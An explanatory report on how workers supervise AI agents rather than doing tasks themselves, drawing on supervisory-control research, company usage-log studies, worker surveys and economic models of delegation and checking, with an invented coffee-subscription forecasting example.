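# Human Oversight of AI Agents When Workers Supervise Tasks Instead of Doing Them

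## From using an AI assistant to supervising an AI agent

An AI assistant answers questions or drafts text in conversation, while the person carries out the steps of the task. An AI agent plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as files, code and websites. The person sets the goal, approves some of the agent's actions, checks the result and steps in when needed, which researchers call supervising or overseeing the agent. Software developers were the first large group to work this way, and others are following. Ong, Tambe and Chatterji (2026) studied usage records from OpenAI's agent Codex and found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development.

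Companies that sell both AI assistants and AI agents distinguish them in much the same way. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents its office-work agent, Cowork, as a move from conversational AI to delegating work. Anthropic's product documentation, *Overview*, invites users to describe an outcome and come back later to finished files. Yang and Ma (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compared two products from Perplexity, where Ma works. Perplexity Search answers a question with cited sources, while Perplexity Computer takes a description of an outcome and produces a document, a spreadsheet or a working website. In sessions that opened with nearly identical requests, Computer worked on its own for an average of 26 minutes and Search for 33 seconds.

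### One forecast, made twice

An invented example shows the difference. A marketing manager at a coffee subscription company wants a list of the current customers who are most likely to cancel, so that she can send them an offer. She has no training in statistics, but she has last year's sales records for 12,000 customers, 720 of whom cancelled.

She first tries an assistant. It explains that she needs a table with one row per customer and a column that marks who left, and a statistical model that finds the patterns that came before a cancellation. She has to build the table herself and decide whether a customer who paused deliveries for four months has "left". She runs the code that the assistant drafted, gets an error, pastes the error back and tries again. This may take her a week, and she may well give up. But the work requires her to look at each column of the records and decide what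 to do with it.

With an agent, she opens access to the folder and asks in two sentences for a forecast of which customers will leave, presented as a ranked list with a short report. This is delegation, giving an agent a goal and the authority to decide how to reach it. Forty minutes later she has the list, two charts and a report giving the forecast's accuracy on last year's customers as 97%. A run is the stretch of work an agent does between two messages from the person. During this run, the agent decided what counts as leaving, how to treat missing dates, which columns to use and how to test the result. She may not know that there were any such choices to make.

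Suppose the forecast is worthless because the agent relied on the voucher column to predict who would leave. The company sends a "win-back" voucher to half of the customers who cancel, after they have cancelled. Last year, 360 of the 720 customers who left received one, and nobody else did. A forecast that marks those 360 as leavers and everyone else as loyal is right about 11,640 of 12,000 customers, or 97%. That is only three percentage points better than forecasting that nobody leaves. No present customer has received the voucher, so the column can't show which of them will leave. Statisticians call this fault leakage, because information from after the event has leaked into the data used to predict it. The manager knows what the voucher is and when it goes out, but she doesn't know that this matters to the forecast.

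### The supervisor's jobs

Engineers studied people who oversee machines long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, use the term supervisory control for everything a person does when working through a computer on a complex, partly automatic process. The term comes from an analogy with managing staff, who turn a supervisor's general directives into detailed actions and report back in summary. They had in mind aircraft, ships, power plants and industrial robots. In all of these settings, they saw the supervisor repeat the same cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary and learning from the experience.

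Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, looked at how well that cycle fits AI agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervised. Planning and instructing had largely merged, because an agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language. Review of the finished work, which Sheridan had counted as part of monitoring, had become a separate job. For someone like the marketing manager, supervision consists of six jobs: specify, approve, watch, check, correct and accept.

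Specifying means saying what the result should be and where the limits lie. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they did much of this before a run began. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others drafted the plan with the agent, divided the task into small pieces they could test separately, or wrote the core of the code themselves to show what they meant. They did this largely to reduce later review and repair. A single sentence from the marketing manager, telling the agent to use only information that existed before the customer cancelled, would probably have kept the voucher out of the forecast. But the manager would have needed to know something about leakage to think of writing it.

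Next, the person responds to approval prompts, which are pauses in which the agent asks permission to act. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* describes a typical arrangement: the user picks the folders and tools, every deletion needs approval, and a setting makes Claude show its plan and wait before it does anything significant. The manager can judge a request to delete a file. She is less able to judge a plan that proposes a particular forecasting method and lists 31 columns of the sales records as inputs, including the voucher. She approves it because she wants her list. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that good approval means assessing each decision as an expert in the task would, and that the person who has to do this is also a user with a goal of their own.

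While the agent works, a worker can watch it and stop it if it strays, but few people watch closely. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked. They glanced at it, or took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Some of the developers in the study by Park and colleagues left the agent alone and did other work, and one watched YouTube. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reviewing every action would destroy the autonomy that made the agent worth using, so supervision has to move to before and after the run. Passi and Singh (2026) observe in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button helps only if the user can tell what the agent has done and when to press the button.

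Supervising an agent therefore consists mostly of checking whether the result is correct and fit for its purpose. Looking at the result alone may not be enough. Passi and Singh spent time in a biology laboratory that tests agents on its own routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The right procedure was to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the permitted margin and the test counted them as correct. The team found the error only when it reviewed the agent's steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", which he could see because he knew how his field does the calculation.

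Just reading the steps is a lot of work. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The marketing manager could open the record of her agent's run, but the voucher column would appear there among many other things that meant nothing to her.

When checking turned up a fault, the developers in the study by Park and colleagues either told the agent what was wrong or fixed it themselves if that was quicker. The manager can only tell the agent, which may change other things while fixing the fault. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the code all over again after each round of corrections.

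Finally, the supervisor accepts the work, deciding it is good enough to use. The manager does this when she sends the offers and spends the budget. She can do it without having done any of the earlier jobs properly, because the finished list looks the same whether or not she did them.

### Why the hard part stays with the person

The classic account of what goes wrong in jobs like this is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits. She describes designers who think of the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, leaving the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that includes the hard cases, such as diagnosing a fault that nobody foresaw. Automating the easy tasks can make the hard ones harder still, because routine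 control kept the operator in practice and informed about the state of the plant.

Bainbridge argues that an operator who only monitors an automatic system "has been given an impossible task". To notice that a process is going wrong, the operator needs to know what it would look like if it were going right. The company also installed the system because it does the job better than the operator, yet it now asks the operator to confirm that the system is working. If the computer makes the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough to make them, the operator has no good basis for accepting some and rejecting others.

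Some of Bainbridge's concerns apply to AI agents better than others. She worried about failures that leave an operator seconds or minutes to act, whereas the marketing manager can take a week to think about the coffee forecast or show it to a colleague. Bainbridge's point about knowing what correct behaviour looks like applies fully. In one respect the manager is worse off than the monitors of Bainbridge's day, because she has never built a forecast, while they had mostly run their plants by hand. Bainbridge feared for later generations who would not have that experience.

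### What language-model agents change

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older automation, which worked through predefined procedures with a fixed set of possible actions, with agents, which have to interpret vague instructions. A pilot gives an autopilot a heading and an altitude, for example, while the manager's agent had to interpret the word "leave". As Passi and Singh put it, the person hands over discretion along with the labour. The agent can therefore meet the request as worded without producing what the person needed. Such failures can be hard to see. When Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users a range of ways in which agents go wrong, the users thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. The users rated described scenarios, so the ratings measure what they expect to miss, which may differ from what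 they do miss.

The range of tasks is also open-ended. A plant operator is trained to oversee one plant, but a person supervising an agent can have it build a forecast in the morning and draft a supplier contract in the afternoon. The knowledge that would help her check the forecast wouldn't help her check the contract. The standard of success is less definite too. Baum and colleagues note that Sheridan's framework assumed physical systems with a clear ground truth, such as whether an aircraft holds its altitude. The coffee company will learn how good its forecast was only over the following months, and even then, customers who stay may have stayed because of the offer.

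AI agents differ from the automation studied in older research mainly in who supervises them. Anyone with an account can give an agent a goal, whereas airlines entrust autopilots only to trained pilots. The people who gain most from an agent are often those who could not have done the task themselves. Earlier researchers took the supervisor's expertise for granted and studied how to maintain it.

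A person may be able to oversee work that they could not have done. Company directors oversee lawyers and engineers, and many results are easier to test than to produce. Yang and Ma expect agents to draw people towards tasks with such results. But overseeing an agent differs from managing a person. Baum and colleagues observe that a manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why something matters, and can rely on what the subordinate absorbed from a profession, but that neither is dependable with an agent.

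Some early evidence also suggests that knowing the work helps people supervise an agent. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes how a researcher named Hall had an agent update a published paper with new data. The agent gathered the data, ran the analyses and wrote a draft with little prompting. Hall then paid a graduate student to audit the draft by hand. The student found missing data and coding errors, and Hall concluded that the agent needed close oversight from someone with doctoral-level expertise. This is a single case, but *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people checked a coding agent's work. The better programmers fixed more of the hidden defects, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. Even the weakest programmers in the group could read and write simple code. The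 marketing manager can't read the forecast's code at all, though she knows her customers and when the vouchers go out.

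## What workers hand over and what they keep

The marketing manager in the coffee example gave the agent a goal and left almost everything else to it. The companies that run agents can see how typical she is, because every message and action passes through their systems. In mid-2026, three of them published usage-log studies, which analyze the records of a deployed AI product, usually by having another AI model sort them into categories.

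Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), analyses OpenAI's Codex. Ong, Tambe and Chatterji, who reported Codex's fivefold growth, belong to the same team. The third study, by Yang and Ma, compares two Perplexity products, the assistant Search and the agent Computer.

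| | Anthropic | Johnston and colleagues | Yang and Ma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code | Codex, compared with ChatGPT | Computer, compared with Search |
| Records | About 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people | Accounts of individuals, of organisations and of OpenAI's own staff | 10,000 pairs of sessions with near-identical opening requests |
| Dates | October 2025 to April 2026 | Mainly the four weeks to 11 June 2026 | 27 February to 27 May 2026 |
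| Main measure | Who makes each decision | The agent's share of the AI's output | How long the AI works, and what people write next |
| Researchers | Anthropic | OpenAI staff and paid contractors | Perplexity, with Jeremy Yang of Harvard Business School |

In all three studies, a model read the conversations and assigned the categories. This protects users' privacy because no researcher has to read the conversations, but it also makes mistakes hard to find. Anthropic checked some of its labels against records that Claude Code keeps automatically, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. A strong second model agreed with the labels in most sessions. People could not easily settle the disagreements, because a Claude Code session may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the standard.

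All three companies sell the agents they studied, so they benefit from finding that agents do a lot of work while people stay in charge. That interest is more likely to bias judgements about who decided what than counts of messages, actions and minutes. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the companies' help.

### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's best-known result comes from having a model read the transcript of each session and list all the meaningful decisions in it. The model sorts them into planning decisions, which settle the goal, the approach and when the work is finished, and execution decisions, which settle details such as the files to edit, the code and the commands. It then credits each decision to either Claude or the user, which gives the user's share of each type for every session. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution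 decisions.

To illustrate the counting, suppose the model finds five planning decisions in the coffee forecast: the goal, the format of the result, the definition of "leaving", the forecasting method and the way to test it. The manager chose the goal and the format, so her share of the planning decisions is 40%. She made none of the execution decisions, such as how to treat missing dates, which columns to use and what code to write, so her share of those is zero. Both shares are lower than the average Claude Code user's.

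A share of this sort counts every decision equally. The agent's choice to use the voucher column ruined the forecast, but it would count the same as its choice of a file name. A person can make most of the planning decisions and still leave the one that matters to the agent, especially if it looks like a technical detail. The measure also assigns each decision to either the user or the agent, so it cannot account for a plan that the agent proposed and the user approved with little scrutiny. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed drafted their plans together with the agent, which makes it hard to say who decided what. The automatic records can confirm that code changed, but not whose idea it was.

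So the 70% and the 20% are best taken as a rough sign that people mostly say what they want and the agent mostly works out how to do it. This description may also fit programming better than other work. Writing, fixing and testing code made up 56% of the Claude Code sessions, although the share spent on writing documents and analysing data doubled over the seven months, from about 10% to 20%. People use Computer for a wider mix of work. Yang and Ma sorted 100,000 requests to it and found that 26% were for research and analysis and 19% were for creating documents and similar products. Software was the most common subject, but made up only 14% of requests, followed by finance, marketing, general business and health. Nobody has counted the decisions in Computer sessions the way Anthropic did for Claude Code.

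A typical Claude Code session has about four exchanges. In each, the user writes a message and the agent responds with about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and an average of 2,400 words of output. Some messages lead to more than 100 actions. Even when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, the agent still took about eight actions per message on average. The average was about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

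People who know the subject hand over more at a time. Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A novice's message led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of that gap comes from differences in the work itself. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% more actions from novice to expert, whereas the number more than doubles without those controls.

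The obvious explanation is that people who know the subject can write instructions that carry the agent further before it needs help. The rating method may also account for some of the link between expertise and longer runs, because the model rates expertise partly by how precisely people frame their directions, and precise instructions tend to give the agent more to do. In either case, long runs are not a sign that the user doesn't understand what is happening. The novices in these records let the agent do less on its own, or at least got less out of it per message.

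### How much of the work goes to agents

Johnston and colleagues measured how far people had moved from OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, to its agent, Codex, by counting output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. In the four weeks to 11 June 2026, Codex generated 16.5% of the two products' combined output tokens for people with individual accounts, 63.3% for organisations and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff.

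These figures are shares of the AI's output and exclude anything people do without AI, so they don't show that organisations now delegate almost two thirds of their work. They are also weighted heavily towards a small number of busy users. Only 17.3% of organisational users and fewer than 1% of individual users used Codex in those four weeks. An agent that works for an hour generates far more text than an assistant that answers a question, so a few people who use agents intensively can account for more of the output than a large number who don't.

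The difference also shows within single occupations. Codex generated 88.3% of all the tokens that engineers at organisations used, but its share for the average engineer was 26.8%. Among people in legal jobs, the two figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. The lower figure in each pair is more relevant to how jobs have changed because it describes people instead of total output.

Not everyone who opens Codex delegates something. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex involved an external tool, compared with 21.9% of those with ChatGPT. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that tool use is an imperfect sign of delegation, but many of the Codex exchanges without it were presumably just conversation.

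OpenAI's staff have handed the most work to agents, but few employers could match their conditions. They have no usage limits, they get training and tips from colleagues, and many of them work on or near the systems in question. Anthropic likewise cautioned, in a study of its own engineers, that they get new tools early and are in a privileged position. Even at OpenAI, the median employee had Codex running for only 2.5 hours on 11 June, and that figure counts two agents running side by side for an hour as two hours. Johnston and colleagues write that intensive users there delegate to agents and review their work, while most users outside the company still do most of the work themselves.

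### Whether users turn into supervisors

Yang and Ma make the stronger claim that when an agent takes over the execution, "the user's role shifts from operator to supervisor". Their records allow an approximate test of this, because the same person sent nearly the same request to an assistant and to an agent.

To find such cases, Yang and Ma took 100,000 people who had used both products and converted each opening request into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They kept pairs of requests whose similarity exceeded 0.99, where 1 means identical, and drew 10,000 pairs at random. The averages of 26 minutes for Computer and 33 seconds for Search come from these pairs. A minority of very long sessions raises the averages, and the medians are nine minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. They also left out Computer sessions in which the agent only looked things up, which widens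 the gap. People who send the same request to both products may also be trying out the new one, so their habits may differ from those of settled users.

None of this seriously weakens the finding that the agent does much more of the work, but what the person does in the meantime is a separate question. A supervisor would presumably give fewer small instructions than an operator and ask more questions about whether the result is right. Yang and Ma had a model sort the 15,507 follow-up messages from 1,000 of their pairs into ten categories.

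Follow-up messages to Search and Computer were very similar. Requests for verification made up 9.7% of follow-ups to Search and 10.5% of those to Computer, and requests for revision made up 13.9% and 14.1%. Short directives, such as a confirmation or a request to try again, were less common with Computer (9.9%, compared with 11.6% for Search), while requests to add something to the result were more common (14.2%, compared with 12.5%). Yang and Ma describe this as a shift towards higher-order work such as verification and extension. The figures give some support for a shift towards extension, but the difference in verification is 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about one point either way, so there may have been no change in verification.

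The per-session figures support their claim slightly better. People sent more follow-ups to Computer, 8.4 per session against 7.1, so verification requests rose from about 0.69 to 0.88 per session. That is roughly one more request in every five sessions, while the machine did nearly fifty times as much work.

People may check agents' work more than their follow-up messages show. The marketing manager could compare twenty names on her ranked list with the company's customer database without sending the agent a message. Follow-up messages can't distinguish this kind of checking from no checking at all. But the sample also leaves out the least careful users, because Yang and Ma used only pairs in which both sessions had at least two exchanges. That excluded anyone who accepted the agent's first result and left.

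The same difficulty affects the other signs of supervision in the records. Computer paused at least once to get the user's permission or clear up a question in 38% of the matched sessions, against 0.8% for Search. Users rarely stepped in on their own initiative, stopping the AI in 3.7% of Computer sessions and 3.4% of Search sessions, even though Computer's longer runs gave them far more time to do so. Yang and Ma suggest that users largely trust the agent to finish, but the users may instead have been away. In interviews with 25 active users, some described submitting a task before stepping away, or sending off a batch of tasks and checking on them later.

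Satisfaction is just as ambiguous. A model detected signs of displeasure, such as corrections or repeated questions, in what people wrote after 10.8% of Computer's responses and 16.6% of Search's. Yang and Ma treat the lower rate as evidence that Computer's responses were better, and it may well be. But people complain only about faults they notice. The marketing manager with the 97% accuracy and two charts, for example, would have been satisfied.

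Nobody timed the human part of the job either. To estimate how long a whole task takes with Computer, Yang and Ma assumed that the person spends ten minutes writing the request and reviewing the result. The records provide good evidence that users stop operating but very little that they start supervising, at least if supervising includes checking.

### What workers report about their own jobs

Surveys can cover work that logs don't record, but their results depend a good deal on the question asked. One example is a widely quoted figure from *AI at Work* (2026), for which the consulting firm BCG surveyed 11,749 office workers, managers and business leaders in 14 markets. In the chart of results, 47% agree with an item labelled "Roles shifted toward managing and directing AI", 30% disagree and the rest are neutral.

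BCG (2026) presented this to the press as 47% of respondents spending more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. Its own article on the survey made the weaker claim that close to half or more report spending more time reviewing AI output or directing AI (BCG, 2026). Someone who gave AI no instructions last year and now spends two hours a week on it has a role that has shifted and spends more time directing AI than before, but she still spends less time on that than on the work itself. The chart label is closest to what respondents saw, and it supports only the weaker claim.

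Many of the people who agreed with the survey's item on "managing and directing AI" were probably thinking of an assistant rather than an agent. Only 30% of the regular AI users said that their organisation had built agents into its workflows, though another 50% reported experiments or pilots, and 52% of all respondents had a limited understanding of what an AI agent is. About two thirds of the sample were also managers or leaders, who directed other people's work long before they directed any AI. On a separate item, which bears most directly on checking, 52% agreed that they now spend more time reviewing and correcting AI output, and 25% disagreed.

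*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that workers who use AI for a task usually use it for only part of the task. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July 2026, drawn from a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling addresses so that it represents the population. The survey covered ten tasks, such as analysing data or maintaining records, and people used AI for all ten. Handing over all or nearly all of a task was most common in designing computer systems and software, at 10%, and was below 7% for every other task.

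The "one in five" in the title refers to the 20% who said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. These teams were already delegating the task, so the change is in who does it and perhaps in how well the person delegating it can judge the result. A marketing team that used to pay an analyst for forecasts relied on the analyst to know about leakage, even if nobody on the team had heard of it.

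Epoch AI also asked people what they do with the output. They used 66% of it unchanged or with only minor edits, and substantially redid 5%. They left only 6% completely untouched, so most people changed at least a few words. These figures don't measure checking, because someone can correct a report's tone without looking at its numbers, or check every number and find nothing to correct.

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much time workers spend on "botsitting", which it defines as the labour of making AI usable. It surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. They reported an average of 6.4 hours of botsitting a week: 2.3 hours supplying the AI with background information, 2.2 supervising its output, 1.7 tracking down and fixing its mistakes, and the rest on clean-up and switching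 between tools. Botsitting took up 37% of their time with AI, slightly more than the 36% they spent using it to produce work.

These workers spent about 3.9 of the 6.4 hours checking and correcting, and most of the rest on something closer to specifying. If they remember their weeks correctly, this is a substantial part of the job. But they were describing AI tools in general, and they answered in December 2025 and January 2026, before most of the growth in agents, so the hours are mainly evidence about supervising assistants.

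Glean, which published the survey, also has a stake in the results because it sells software that connects AI tools to a company's internal information. Its announcement of the survey, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), attributes the lost gains to a lack of context, and supplying context is the largest item in the 6.4 hours. However, Hinds and colleagues consider verifying high-stakes output a productive form of botsitting. People who reported that AI had improved both their productivity and their quality spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported little benefit.

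The survey's most worrying figure for oversight is that 41% of workers sometimes deliver AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked. They accepted the work by passing it on, but it is difficult to see how they could have checked it properly. A higher figure from the same survey, 69%, has had more attention, but it includes lapses such as using tools the employer hasn't approved, which has nothing to do with whether anyone read the output.

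### New duties, old title and pay

Workers whose jobs change from doing the work to directing and checking it may reasonably ask whether they still have the same job. Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots* presents the complaint that employees have taken on a manager's duties without a manager's title or pay. They tell agents what to do, review the output, ask for changes, and answer for whatever the company publishes or sells.

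The article draws on *Business Insider* interviews, including one with Sinda Khenine, an engineer at the appliance maker Electrolux who is also starting her own company. She went into software because she wanted to build things. Now she picks the models, gives them context and rules, checks what they produce and fits the pieces together. This coordination takes most of her effort and leaves less for the engineering problem. Khenine also manages people, and finds that agents can be more demanding because they need extensive setup and then continued attention. But she says building her company alone would have been ten times harder without them.

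Entrepreneur gives no figure for how many workers have taken on such duties without a raise, so the complaint rests on individual cases. The surveys offer some indirect evidence. Glean reports that 84% of workers at the organisations it considers most transformed by AI say their employer formally rewards AI skills, compared with 48% of workers elsewhere. A formal reward need not be a raise, but the gap suggests that many employers expect AI skills without rewarding them. In BCG's survey, 72% said AI had changed the skills expected of them, but only 36% felt properly trained. Half of those who used AI regularly and had heard of agents said their company had no clear guidance on managing teams of people and AI.

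Yet most of the people affected don't seem unhappy about the change. Two thirds of regular AI users told BCG they enjoyed their work more since adopting AI, although 41% also reported more mental strain. Leaders were the most likely to report greater enjoyment (77%), and employees without managerial responsibilities were the least likely (57%). One possible reason is that leaders have always directed other people's work, and have the title and salary for doing so.

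It is less clear than the complaint implies that the new duties deserve more pay. Asking for a forecast takes less skill than building one, and a company might use this to argue against a raise. But judging whether the forecast is any good may take as much knowledge as building it, and an employer who pays workers only for requesting forecasts has little reason to expect them to evaluate the results too.

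## Why delegation leads people to longer and harder tasks

The coffee company's marketing manager didn't have a week to build a forecast with an assistant, so she probably wouldn't have made one without an agent. Having delegated it, she now has to judge work that she would never have started on her own.

Yang, Ma and colleagues explain in economic terms why delegation should often lead people to longer and harder tasks. Their explanation rests mainly on the assumptions that an agent takes more effort to start than an assistant does, and that it takes less effort for each step after that.

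### How cheaper steps make room for longer tasks

In the model, every task consists of steps, such as looking something up, doing a calculation or running some code. A person spends a fixed amount of effort on each task and additional effort on each step. An assistant requires little fixed effort, because the person only has to ask a question to begin, but each step takes a lot of effort, because the person has to plan it, read the answer and carry it out. An agent requires more fixed effort, because the person has to describe the goal carefully and later review the result. Each step adds little, because the agent does it.

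If f is the fixed cost, m the cost per step and s the number of steps, a task costs f + m × s. An agent and a conversational assistant ("conv") cost the same when

f_conv + m_conv × s = f_agent + m_agent × s

Solving for s gives the break-even length:

s* = (f_agent − f_conv) / (m_conv − m_agent)

The break-even length is the extra cost of starting an agent divided by what the agent saves on each step. The agent is cheaper than the assistant only for tasks longer than this, and its advantage grows with each additional step.

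The person also has a limited budget of time or money and chooses the most valuable set of tasks that fits within it. An unfinished task is worth nothing, and a longer task is worth at least as much as a shorter one.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with four tasks and a budget of 87. The assistant costs 1 to start and 17 per step, and the agent costs 18 to start and 1 per step. The break-even length is therefore 17/16 steps, or just over one.

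| Steps in the task | Value | Cost with the assistant | Cost with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| 3 | 70 | 52 | 21 |
| 10 | 200 | 171 | 28 |

With only the assistant, the person cannot complete the ten-step task. The best choice is to do the two-step and three-step tasks, which together use the whole budget of 87 and are worth 120. With the agent available, those two tasks use 41, which leaves 46 for the ten-step task with the agent (28) and the one-step task with the assistant (18). The person now completes all four tasks, worth 340, on the same budget.

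Most of the gain comes from tasks the person did not do before. Value minus cost rises by 220, with 174 coming from the two new tasks and 46 from savings on the two old ones. Measuring only how much faster people do their old work would miss most of the benefit and most of the additional work that somebody has to check.

People also take on the one-step task, even though the agent doesn't help with it, because the agent has freed up part of the budget. So agents may lead people to take on more small tasks as well as longer ones. Yang and colleagues found some evidence of this. They compared 61,913 people who started using Perplexity's agent, Computer, with a similar number who didn't but had the same subscription, main topic and level of activity. Those who started using Computer then sent about one more request a day to the assistant, Search, than the others did. The matching could not rule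 out that a busy new project led some people to use both products more.

### When longer tasks take longer to check

This example counts reviewing the agent's work as part of its fixed cost, so checking ten steps takes no more effort than checking two. It therefore leaves out an important choice for the supervisor, which is how much of the work to check.

Suppose instead that checking adds 2 for every step the agent takes. Using the agent now takes 18 + 3s of the budget, or 24 for the two-step task, 27 for the three-step task and 48 for the ten-step task. The agent still uses much less of the budget than the assistant on all three, but doing all four tasks would take 117, which is more than the 87 available. The best set that fits is the three-step and ten-step tasks, which together use 75 and are worth 270. The remaining 12 isn't enough for another task.

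A person who skips the checks can go back to doing all four tasks and appears to gain 70, but her real gain depends on how often the agent is wrong. The agent's work accounts for 320 of the 340 units of value. If checks would have caught every fault and repairs required no extra work, skipping them leaves her worse off once faults destroy more than about 22% of the agent's 320 units. But a person who doesn't check is unlikely to know whether losses have passed that level.

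She could also check only the ten-step task. That would leave enough for the three-step task, unchecked, and the one-step task with the assistant, for a total value of 290. This beats checking everything as long as the agent rarely gets three-step tasks wrong. A budget for checking would leave people with fewer tasks, but it would not necessarily keep them away from long ones, because the ten-step task is worth doing in every version of the example.

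Other economists have also assumed that checking takes a fixed amount of effort. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies how a firm should divide a sequence of steps between people and AI. A run of consecutive AI steps forms a "chain", and a person verifies only the output of the last step. Their example is a data scientist who finds data, analyses it and drafts a report. They assume that checking the report takes the same effort whether the AI wrote only the report or also did the analysis.

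This gives firms another reason to delegate longer tasks. If a person takes over a step in the middle of a chain, the chain breaks and somebody has to do another check. A firm may therefore leave the step to the AI even if a person would do it better. The only drawback of a longer chain is a lower chance that all of it succeeds. Demirer and colleagues also expect better AI to make little difference until it is reliable enough to make a longer chain worthwhile, at which point the firm hands over several steps at once. Records of how people use Claude fit part of this account, since similar steps are more likely to go to AI in workflows where the neighbouring steps do too.

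Whether checking takes a fixed amount of effort depends on what the person has to look at. Somebody who asks for a booking page can make a test booking, and it hardly matters how many files the agent wrote. By contrast, checking the coffee forecast depends on who did the analysis. If an analyst had built it properly and the agent had only written the report, the manager could compare the report with the analyst's figures. Because the agent also did the analysis, somebody needs to look through its steps to see where the 97% came from. Reading the report takes the manager the same time in both cases, but it is not an adequate check when the agent did the analysis.

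*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) assigns a cost to checking, which rises faster the more thoroughly a worker checks. It also treats the worker's interests as separate from the employer's. In the paper's example, the AI gets a task right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The employer also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort.

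If a task takes a worker 4 units of effort to do by hand, doing it is worth an average of 0.5 to the worker and 6.3 to the employer. Handing it to the AI without checking the result is worth 3.1 to the worker and 4.9 to the employer, so delegating benefits the worker at the employer's expense. If the worker is bad enough at finding errors, even a little checking takes more effort than it is worth to them, so they rationally do none. A worker who can find about half of the AI's errors with reasonable effort will check, which raises the employer's result to about 8.1.

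In this model, workers can stop checking even if they aren't lazy and don't trust the AI too much. The numbers are invented, and a professional who cares about doing good work may lose far more than 6 from a failure. But the model suggests that an employer can't assume workers will check just because checking is worthwhile for the company.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the problem to grow because computing gets cheaper and human attention does not. In the four-task example with checks, checking already accounts for two thirds of the agent's cost per step. If the agent's steps became free, checking would account for all of the cost. Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms will find it profitable to use unchecked work while other people bear some of the damage. They also suggest that AI first caught on for chat, images and short pieces of code because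 people can check those in seconds. Their argument is theoretical, and it would be much weaker if better tools made checking cheaper.

### Evidence that tasks have grown

Usage records from Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic broadly fit the idea that people give agents longer and harder tasks. None measures how much a finished task was worth to the person who asked for it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot test their model's implications for value.

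To compare difficulty, the researchers sampled one opening request to Computer and one to Search from each of 5,000 people who used both Perplexity products. A model then rated what each request demanded. Half of the requests to Computer involved creating something new, such as a report, a design or a program, compared with 26% of those to Search. The model also judged which of 33 areas of knowledge, such as law, design or mathematics, a person would need to do each task well. It judged that 51% of the requests to Computer required three or more areas, compared with 17% of those to Search.

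These gaps are probably overstated. Yang and colleagues again kept only the Computer sessions in which the agent did more than look things up, but they didn't filter the Search sessions this way. A session in which an agent writes a file is more likely to involve creating something.

They also report that 23% of the Computer requests included an occupational task that did not appear in any of the Search requests. This is weak evidence of new work, because they used a list of 18,796 very specific tasks, and many would appear in only one set of requests by chance. With a list of 332 broader activities, the share was below 1%.

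Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need, without AI, to do what individual Codex users asked for. The share of users who made at least one request in a month that would have taken a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share who made at least one request of more than an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

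The share of users with at least one long task can rise just because people make more requests, but heavier use is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the mix of request lengths had stayed the same, each person would have had to make nearly three times as many requests to account for the rise in one-hour tasks. That increase would have raised the share of users with an eight-hour task to only about 6%. This rough calculation treats all users alike, but it suggests that requests also became longer.

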